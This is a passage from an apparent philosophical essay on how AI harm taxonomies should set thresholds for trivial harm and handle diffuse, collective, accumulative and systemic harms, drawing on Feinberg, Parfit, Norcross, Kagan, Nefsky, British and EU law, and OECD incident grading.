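The word "sufficient" is a bigger problem. Someone writing a book has an interest in finishing it, and retyping a question takes ten seconds that she could have spent writing. Feinberg presumably wouldn't count this, but the test sets no minimum delay. It also sorts experiences by their effect on a person's aims rather than by how bad they are. If a faulty robot gives a worker an agonising electric shock that lasts a second and leaves no trace, he may go straight back to work with all his interests intact, but a safety engineer would certainly want to record the shock.

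People can also disagree about what someone's interests are. Diberardino and colleagues point out that a person may claim a stake in something when others find that claim surprising or unreasonable. Another person may have adapted to bad circumstances and feel no setback where most people would see an obvious one. These disagreements are about what is good for the person, so they are still prudential.

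Diberardino and colleagues come closer to a moral test when they say that an offence is harmful only if it is reasonable to take offence. They consider how long the cause lasts and whether the person can get away from it, both of which affect how bad the experience is. The smell of dog mess, for example, does no harm to someone who can walk on. But they also ask whether the person sought out the situation knowing it would be unpleasant. A user who provokes a chatbot into insulting him may be just as upset as one who did nothing to invite it. He has less ground for complaint, but that bears on whether anyone wronged him rather than how upset he is. Feinberg's test is prudential if an assessor considers only the effect on the person, and at least partly moralised if the assessor also asks whether the person has a right to be upset.

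### The York group's low threshold

Fearnley and colleagues prefer to filter out trivial harms during risk evaluation. They want safety assessments to cover psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They deliberately set a low threshold, so the definition includes temporary frustration, sadness and anger as well as new or worsening mental illness. By this definition, all three users of the chatbot have suffered psychological harm.

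They reject a higher threshold, such as requiring a medical diagnosis, because it could fail to reflect how people experience these systems. One of their examples is a user who asked Google's Gemini a question about households led by grandparents and received a reply telling him to die. Someone could find such a reply very distressing without developing a diagnosable condition.

They set a low threshold for harm, but they hold that a system that poses a risk of psychological harm may still be safe if the risk is acceptable. They illustrate the assessment with a bow-tie diagram centred on an unwanted event, here a chatbot's toxic output. The left side shows the event's causes, such as developers' failure to monitor the system, and measures to prevent it, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts. The right side shows its consequences, including major and minor psychological harms, and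 measures to limit the damage, such as a cap on how often people can interact with the chatbot.

The approach suits an amoral notion of harm, because an assessor can record distress before anyone decides how much of it users should have to put up with. However, some filtering happens earlier, because whoever draws the diagram has to decide which consequences to include. A busy assessor will probably leave out ten seconds' irritation without writing down why.

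Fearnley and colleagues would also exclude large systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, from safety assessments, mainly because existing methods cannot identify or estimate them well. They therefore count a moment's frustration as a harm relevant to safety, but not lasting damage to a country's elections. They regard that damage as a matter for AI ethics, not as trivial, but an organisation that acted only on its safety assessment would miss it.

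### Vertical concept creep

The York group's proposal is an example of concept creep. Fearnley and Habli call this creep "vertical" when a concept spreads to milder cases. Safety engineers have traditionally been concerned with death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological injury. Some AI researchers now want safety tests to cover offensive language and effects on users' emotional well-being.

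Fearnley and Habli attribute the change partly to the technology, since older machines could not hold intimate conversations. They also point to concern for vulnerable people, because an effect that is mild for most users can be significant for someone already ill or isolated. They give examples from research and policy but do not measure how often people use "safety" in the broader sense, so their evidence shows the direction of the change better than its extent.

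Fearnley and Habli write that a broader concept of harm can help people notice suffering they used to overlook and assess more of what a system does to its users. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, because developers have to specify which harms they considered. But it can also lead people to treat everyday experiences as pathological and make severe cases seem less important. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept may become too broad to be useful in practice.

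Broadening the concept of harm can make severe cases less visible. Suppose a database records 10 severe psychological injuries from chatbots a year, and its editors then lower the threshold and add 990 cases of frustration. The total rises a hundredfold and the share of severe cases falls to 1 per cent, although the chatbots are no more dangerous than before. A severity score for each entry would let readers count the 10 severe cases separately, but someone would still have to record the other 990.

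### Thresholds in law and incident reporting

Legislators cannot leave every small harm to a later assessment, because people need to know in advance what the law forbids. In Britain, it used to be a crime to send a message one knew to be false in order to cause "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety". *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, called this threshold too low. It recommended making it an offence to send a knowingly false message with intent to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm". The commission meant this to include distress and anxiety, but not annoyance or inconvenience.

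Parliament adopted the phrase in an offence in the Online Safety Act 2023, under *Communications offences*. The offence also requires that the sender had no reasonable excuse, but the harm need not occur. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write a convincing message telling a woman that her brother has died. If the sender intends to cause her real distress, he probably commits the offence, but if he sends her a false train timetable to annoy her, he probably doesn't.

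The Act does not define "non-trivial". The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Communications Offences*, tells prosecutors to be clear about how and why the intended harm was more than trivial. An organisation of magistrates' legal advisers had already told the Law Commission that the term was hard to define. The fact-checking charity Full Fact's *False communication offence risks unintended damage to freedom of expression* (2022) objected that such a vague definition could not work at the scale of the internet and might encourage platforms to remove content inappropriately. Platforms need a clearer definition than courts do because they have to sort millions of messages and cannot examine each one at length.

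The commission set a higher threshold for a broader offence that would also have covered true messages. For this offence, the sender had to intend, and be likely to cause, at least "serious distress", which the commission described as a big harm, not just a more than trivial one. It argued that knowingly false messages are less useful than misleading but true ones, and easier to justify restricting. Philp (2022), the responsible minister, accepted both recommendations in *Government interim response to the Law Commission's Modernising Communications Offences report*, but only the false messages offence became law.

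This is good evidence that a legal threshold can depend on moral considerations. If a lie and a misleading truth caused two people equal distress, the commission would have set a higher threshold for the second case because of the value of free speech. But these thresholds govern what the state may punish, and the commission didn't deny that milder distress is a harm. Copying them into a taxonomy would mean using them for a purpose they were not designed for.

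The EU AI Act also uses different thresholds for different purposes. The 2021 draft, which Fearnley and colleagues quote, would have banned certain manipulative systems likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". The final version requires "significant harm", which the preamble explains in terms of sufficiently important effects on health or financial interests. Someone still has to decide which effects are important enough. Providers of high-risk systems must also report any "serious incident". Harm to health, property or the environment has to be serious to count as one, but the definition sets no minimum for breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights. A provider could therefore have to report the biased rejection of the job applicant who lost nothing by it, even though it might not have to report a user's sprained wrist.

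The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, grades incidents by severity instead of excluding mild ones. Its definition of an ordinary AI incident requires actual harm but sets no minimum size. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health or something comparable. An AI disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using only its own resources.

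| Threshold | What it decides | What sets the line |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-trivial" harm, Online Safety Act | Whether sending a knowingly false message is a crime | The size of the intended harm, weighed against free speech |
| "Significant harm", EU AI Act | Whether a manipulative system is banned | The importance of its effects, with no figure given |
| "Serious incident", EU AI Act | Whether a provider must report | Size for injury and damage, legality for rights |
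| "Serious incident", OECD | Which grade an incident receives | The size and kind of harm |
| "Disaster", OECD | Which grade an incident receives | Whether a community can cope |

The threshold for a disaster is the most factual of these, because one can investigate whether a town needed outside help without deciding how much its losses matter. But it is little help in separating irritation from harm.

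### Is every threshold a moral choice?

Not every line between trivial and non-trivial harm is a moral choice, even though such lines determine which losses people may ignore. Suppose researchers measure distress with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and the same person's score varies by about 3 points from day to day for no apparent reason. The researchers can disregard changes of less than 3 points in an individual because they can't detect them, without judging that the changes don't matter. If they average the scores of thousands of users, most of the random variation cancels out, so they need another reason to ignore small changes.

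The effort of recording harms can also justify a threshold without a moral judgement, at least when the same person does the recording and suffers the harm. Someone who keeps a diary of her headaches may leave out the mild ones because writing them down is more trouble than it is worth, and that choice concerns only her own good. A company that declines to record its users' irritation, however, saves its own money while its users bear the losses. Its decision may well be justified, given how little each user loses, but justifying it requires weighing one party's interests against another's.

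The way an organisation measures triviality can also favour some people over others. If a bank records only software errors that lose a customer more than £20, it will disregard a sum that a rich customer would not notice but a poor one needs for food. Similarly, a rule that a two-minute delay is always trivial disadvantages someone using a chatbot to get help during a panic attack. The Law Commission's broader offence would have allowed for such differences by requiring courts to consider the characteristics of the people likely to see a message.

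Measuring triviality by the effect on the person who bears the loss avoids this bias and requires only a prudential judgement. The bank would have to find out how much losing £20 would affect each customer, or set the threshold low enough to count losses that matter to its poorest customers. Either option would cost the bank more, and how much it should spend to avoid overlooking its poorer customers is a moral question.

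## What happens when harm is spread over many people or many causes?

Diffuse harms are spread over many people, many causes or a long time, so it is hard to tell who suffers them or who is responsible. They take at least three forms. A slow chatbot may waste a few seconds of each user's time, across millions of users. A thousand websites may each publish an AI-written article repeating the same false story about a dentist, who loses her practice even though no single article made a difference. And AI-generated propaganda may weaken a country's elections without making any one voter noticeably worse off.

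### Fifteen seconds from each of 200 million people

Suppose an update slows a chatbot down, and each of its 200 million daily users waits an extra 15 seconds a day. The total is:

200,000,000 × 15 seconds = 3 billion seconds ≈ 95 years

Together, users lose more than a typical human lifetime every day, but each loses only about an hour and a half a year. Philosophers disagree about which figure shows how bad the delay is.

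Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding up such losses. He argues that a consequentialist, who holds that only results make acts right or wrong, should accept that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than the death of one innocent person. A sprained ankle is worse than a headache, but billions of people having headaches is worse than one person spraining an ankle. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilations, enough of which are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, so that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then enough headaches are worse than a death. The same series could start with 15-second delays.

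A consequentialist could avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of the steps. She might say that one death is worse than any number of mutilations, but Norcross doubts that anyone who thought about it seriously would prefer the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe to a single death. She could instead deny that "worse than" is transitive, but then some choices have no acceptable answer. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, then each option is worse than one of the others.

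Norcross adds that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives a year, and the main loss would be convenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. One objection is that drivers choose the risk and share the benefit. Norcross answers that the dead include children who had no say in how they travelled, and people who stay away from cars but breathe their fumes. The comparison is still weaker than he needs, because most drivers weigh a tiny risk to themselves against time they save, whereas someone who dies to cure other people's headaches makes no such trade.

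The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition as a way to decide what people owe one another. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes his best-known example. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks Jones should not have to wait until the match ends, however many people are watching. He holds that objections to a moral principle must come from individuals, and that no single viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's. Bertram doubts that the example reflects most people's moral convictions, though he seems to be thinking mainly of football fans.

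Zhang (2024) notes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon's approach explains well why we should save one life rather than prevent many headaches, but does not readily explain why it is better to save many lives than one. Scanlon answers that numbers can break a tie between equal burdens, but according to Zhang, this has not persuaded Scanlon's critics.

In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit argues that Scanlon has misidentified the utilitarians' mistake, which is to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed. He thinks they are right to count numbers. Suppose Jack and a million other people will all die at 30, and doctors can give either Jack 40 more years or everyone, including Jack, 5 more years. Scanlon's view implies that they should give Jack the 40 years, which Parfit calls clearly false. But if the others were going to live to 70 anyway,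 Parfit finds it fairly plausible to help Jack rather than give 5 extra years to each of twenty other people. The gains are the same size in both cases, but the others would be worse off without them in the first.

Parfit's cases don't settle what to say about the chatbot, because five years is a significant gain for each person and 15 seconds is not. But his concern with distribution suggests that a total of 95 years leaves out the important fact that nobody who waits ends up badly off. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) describes the wider debate as at a stalemate after 50 years.

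### What a single severity score decides

An assessor who gives each harm one severity score has to take a side in this dispute. Suppose the chatbot also gives wrong advice about medicines, which kills one user a day, and each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The developer can fix only one of the two faults this month. The table compares three ways of scoring a day's harm.

| Scoring rule | Delay | Fatal advice | Worse fault |
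|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all the time lost | 95 years | 40 years | Delay |
| Count waiting as a tenth as bad as losing the same amount of life, then add | 9.5 years | 40 years | Fatal advice |
| Take the largest loss to any one person | 15 seconds | 40 years | Fatal advice |

The second rule is more reasonable than the first, since someone who is waiting is still alive. How bad it is to wait is a prudential question, so an amoral taxonomy can include that weighting. But the weighting doesn't settle the disagreement, because with 2 billion chatbot users the weighted total would be 95 years, and the delay would again count as worse than the deaths. The third rule gives the same answer for any number of users, which Scanlon's followers want and Norcross rejects.

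An assessor who multiplies the number of people affected by the average severity agrees in practice with Norcross that enough headaches can be worse than a death. She could accept that ranking without using it to decide what to do. Norcross points out that someone can think many headaches are a worse outcome than one death and still think it wrong to kill a person to prevent the headaches. But a developer who fixes faults in order of their scores is using the ranking to decide what to do.

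As with the welfare office's claimants, the assessor can avoid taking a side by recording "200 million people, 15 seconds each" and leaving the question of whether to add up the losses for the moral evaluation. She should also check whether the losses are equally serious. If one user in ten million is asking how to stop severe bleeding, 20 people a day lose 15 seconds they badly needed. Those cases should have their own entry, whatever one thinks about adding up small losses.

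### The harmless torturers

In the dentist's case, by contrast, one person suffers a large loss to which a thousand websites contribute. The standard example of this structure is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As Nefsky presents it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, an electric shock machine has a dial with a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next, so each torturer can say that his own turn made no difference, but by the end the victim is in excruciating pain.

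On the counterfactual comparative account, the torturers seem to be right that none of them does any harm. Suppose the false story lowers the dentist's well-being from 80 to 50. If any one website had not published its article, she would still have ended up at 50, so the harm from each article is 50 − 50 = 0, although together the articles lowered her well-being by 30. This differs slightly from the pre-emption problem, in which a single backup cause would have done the same damage, because no article could have ruined her alone.

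Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks what puts an act in the set. A torturer whose turn made no difference to the pain can deny that he is among those who caused it. She discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's view that people take part in a collective action when they intend to contribute to a shared project. That might cover the torturers, but drivers have no joint project of warming the climate, and the websites' owners may never have heard of one another. Nefsky also doubts that taking part is enough to make someone's act wrong. In one of Kutz's examples, a man fetches drinks for a picnic while his friend spreads the blanket over a flower bed. The man who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology, but he did nothing wrong.

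Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that there are cases in which many acts together cause pain but none of them makes a difference to it. In many apparent examples, he argues, one act works as a trigger. A butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 takes no notice of most sales, but every 25th sale leads to a new order. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer:

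1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The expected harm is therefore the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every sale. Similarly, one of the thousand articles might push the false story onto the first page of search results. If each article is equally likely to be the one that does this, and doing so does the dentist 30 units of harm, the expected harm of each is 30/1,000 = 0.03. This is the usual formula for risk, so an assessor can use it without new theory.

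Dividing the damage equally among the websites would also give 0.03, but Kagan rejects that method. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Under equal division, each of them counts as saving five lives, so the fifth person would seem justified in joining the other four even though he could have saved somebody else instead.

The torture machine is harder, because no single turn seems to trigger anything. One reply is that each turn makes the pain imperceptibly worse. Kagan allows that some losses, such as damage to the dentist's reputation, may be imperceptible if there is more to well-being than experience. But he finds it hard to believe that pain can increase imperceptibly.

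He argues instead that some of the turns must be perceptible. Suppose someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. He answers no when the machine is off and yes at the highest setting. If every setting felt the same as the one before, his answer could never change. So at least one turn changes how he feels, even if his answer only goes from a confident "no" to a hesitant one, and any of the torturers may have made that turn.

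Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky's reply to Kagan exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing that his conclusion was false. The dispute is about vague terms such as "in pain", which has a blurred boundary, as "heap" does. Gunnemyr argues that the best theories of such terms still imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* argues instead that some collective harms have no sharp cutoff and that there may be no fact about whether one more contribution played any causal role. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), which defends consequentialism, argues that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger large changes, and that the expected result is much the same in both cases.

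That result depends on how much contributors know. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains that Nefsky is sceptical about appeals to expected value, partly because suppliers may hold spare stock. A shopper who knows about the stock can be more confident than the averages suggest that her purchase will not trigger anything. Similarly, the expected harm from a website that repeats the false story after everyone has heard it is well below 0.03.

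Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, proposes that an act can help to bring about a good result even if the result would have been the same without it, as long as its contribution was not superfluous. If this also holds for bad results, an early article could have helped to ruin the dentist while a very late one did not. This account is closer than Kagan's probabilities to how people usually assign blame, but it doesn't give an assessor a number to enter.

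These philosophers all accept that the torturers' victim is in agony, but they disagree about what each torturer did and why it was wrong. An assessor can therefore record that the dentist lost her practice before anyone settles how much each website is to blame. This supports classifying harms first, as long as someone assesses the articles together. If each website assessed only its own article by the counterfactual comparative account, all thousand could correctly report no harm.

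### Accumulative harms

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg called such cases "accumulative harms" and used pollution as his main example. The fumes from one factory may hurt nobody, and the factory may make useful things, but when total emissions pass a certain level, the air makes people ill. A law against all fumes would shut down every factory, so legislators have to decide how much each may emit. Feinberg thought that until they do, there may be no way to say whose emissions are wrongful.

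Suppose that rain adds 100 million litres a day to the water under a village. Long-established farms take 80 million litres. Ten data centres have opened since, one after another, and each takes 4 million, which brings the total to 120 million. After some years the villagers' wells run dry. Closing any one data centre would have left the total at 116 million, so the wells would still have run dry, only a little later. Who took too much depends on how one thinks the water should be shared:

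| Rule for sharing the water | Who took too much |
|---|---|
| Earlier users come first | The five newest data centres |
| Everyone cuts back by the same proportion | Every farm and data centre, by a sixth |
| Growing food comes first | All ten data centres, each of which took twice its share |

The villagers have no water under any of these rules. An amoral taxonomy can list their loss immediately, but under the wrongful-setback definition an assessor would first have to find somebody who wronged them. A defender of that definition could say that the farms and data centres together wronged the villagers by taking more than 100 million litres, whatever each was entitled to. This is plausible if the farms and data centres could have agreed on limits, but less so if none of them knew how much the others were taking.

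The case also gives a practical reason to classify the harm first. To set fair limits, a regulator has to know how much total use the wells can sustain and what happens to people when users exceed that amount. The rule that makes one data centre's use wrongful therefore depends on an earlier estimate of the harm.

The assessor still has to make some choices about causes. The wells would have survived without the data centres, but they would also have survived without the farms. Listing only "data centres dried up the village's wells" as an AI harm would be accurate but misleading. The entry should give the farms' 80 million litres alongside the data centres' 40 million, so that readers can make either comparison.

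### When nobody can name a victim

The remaining cases damage a group or an institution. Smuha, who defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, separates harm to individuals and to groups of individuals from "societal harm", which sets back an interest of society at large. If a company uses AI to manipulate voters, each voter may lose very little, and some may not notice or mind, but society still has an interest in fair elections. Smuha compares this with damage to the environment and argues that the law should not depend on individual victims coming forward.

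An amoral notion of harm fits damage to an electoral system less easily, because the system has no well-being of its own. The assessor has to ask how the damage affects people. They may get a worse government or lose some of their influence over it, and both are setbacks whether or not anyone acted wrongly.

People can lose out even when it is impossible to say which people did. Norcross imagines a president who decides to spare one of two condemned prisoners and lets a computer choose between them at random. The vice-president unplugs the computer and both prisoners die. One more person has died than otherwise would have, although there is no fact about which prisoner would have lived. An AI system that makes public health advice less reliable could likewise cause extra deaths even if there is no particular person whose death it caused.

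Parfit describes a harder case, in which there may be no victim at all. A community adopts an energy policy that is somewhat better for its members but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The policy also changes who is born, so the people living with its later effects would never have existed if the community had chosen differently. Their lives are worth living, so the policy is worse for none of them. A lasting change to a country's institutions could have the same effects. These future people would then not be harmed under the counterfactual comparative account, or under one that compares their situation with their own earlier lives.

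Parfit thinks the policy may well still be wrong, because it makes things go worse even though it is worse for nobody. An amoral taxonomy could include an entry for outcomes that are worse in this impersonal sense, but its editors would need to label the entry as something other than harm to a person, because it would not describe a prudential loss.

### Are systemic harms a matter of safety?

Fearnley and colleagues leave systemic harms out of safety assessments mainly for a practical reason. Engineers cannot find these harms by testing a model's outputs, because politics, culture and the economy all influence them and they may take years to appear. Fearnley and colleagues also worry about overloading the field of AI safety. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers.

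They therefore define safe AI as reducing physical and psychological harm, while ethical AI also covers social, moral, cultural, political and economic harm. They suggest treating safe systems as a subset of ethical ones, but their reasoning implies the reverse. If an ethical system must avoid physical and psychological harm and also meet other requirements, then every ethical system is safe, but some safe systems are unethical.

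In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that work on AI safety should also protect rights, justice and democracy. In a passage that Fearnley and colleagues quote, they warn that people use digital technologies to gain power and money when nobody keeps them in check, and that these values suffer as a result.

Both sides want somebody to prevent this damage, so the dispute is largely about whose job it is. Fearnley and Habli explain that this matters because the boundaries of a field affect which risks get funding, whose expertise counts and what governments regulate. Keeping safety distinct from ethics may help to assign responsibilities, and it makes it harder for companies to present general improvements in their models as progress on safety. But Fearnley and Habli accept that some problems, such as unfair algorithms, may belong to both fields, which Fearnley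 and her colleagues had separated more strictly.

The practical argument is convincing when applied to an engineer who has to certify a product, because nobody can run a test showing that a chatbot will not weaken democracy over the next ten years. It is much less convincing as a reason to omit such damage from a taxonomy, which can list a harm without estimating its likelihood. An organisation also needs some record of the harms its safety team has not examined.

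Fearnley and colleagues' account of systemic harm makes their boundary harder to apply. They treat "systemic harms" and "systemic injustices" as the same thing, and describe both as widespread negative effects on communities, social structures or ecosystems. They also cite the philosopher Sally Haslanger, for whom systemic injustice involves an unjust structure that a complex system maintains. Although an assessor can identify a widespread negative effect without using moral terms, she needs a view about justice to identify an unjust structure. If a new technology impoverishes a region without injustice, it is unclear whether she should call that a systemic harm.

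### Missing white-collar jobs

Suppose economists estimate that a country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than they would expect from its past growth. The gap comes from people employers never hired, not from layoffs, and AI is only one possible cause.

The estimated job loss depends on the baseline. If white-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 over the past three years, that drop is less than half the larger estimate, which assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at its earlier rate. Neither is a count of people who are worse off. If the rest of the economy has been adding jobs, some people who would have worked in offices may have taken those jobs instead, for lower or higher pay.

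Whether a graduate who never receives a job offer has suffered a loss depends on the account of harm. She is no worse off than she was as a student, so a comparison with her earlier self shows no loss. If an employer would otherwise have hired her, the counterfactual comparative account implies a serious loss. She will probably never find out, because employers don't keep lists of the people they would have hired. As with Norcross's prisoners, not knowing who lost out does not make the total loss smaller.

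Under the wrongful-setback definition, the missing jobs would probably not count as harm even if AI had caused the whole gap. Employers do not usually owe jobs to strangers, and a firm that buys software instead of hiring a graduate has not wronged her. A rights-based definition gives the same result unless the firm discriminated. This is a serious disadvantage in a taxonomy that governments might use to plan for unemployment. Fearnley and colleagues' boundary would place the graduate's lost income under ethics, as an economic harm, and any distress it causes her under safety, as a psychological harm.

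An amoral definition does not make the missing jobs an AI harm either, because someone still has to show that AI caused them. Higher interest rates and a slowdown after an unusual hiring boom could each explain part of the gap. AI could account for a tenth of it, which would be 150,000 jobs, or for none of it. Economists can measure the gap fairly easily, so Fearnley and colleagues' doubts about estimating systemic harms apply mainly to AI's share.

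A database could record the gap and mark the share due to AI as unknown. AIAAIC's label "potential" would not quite fit, because it is meant for harms that may yet happen. These jobs are already missing, and the doubt is about the cause. A government can help people who cannot find office work without knowing how much of the gap is due to AI, but it needs to know this if it wants AI companies to pay for the help.
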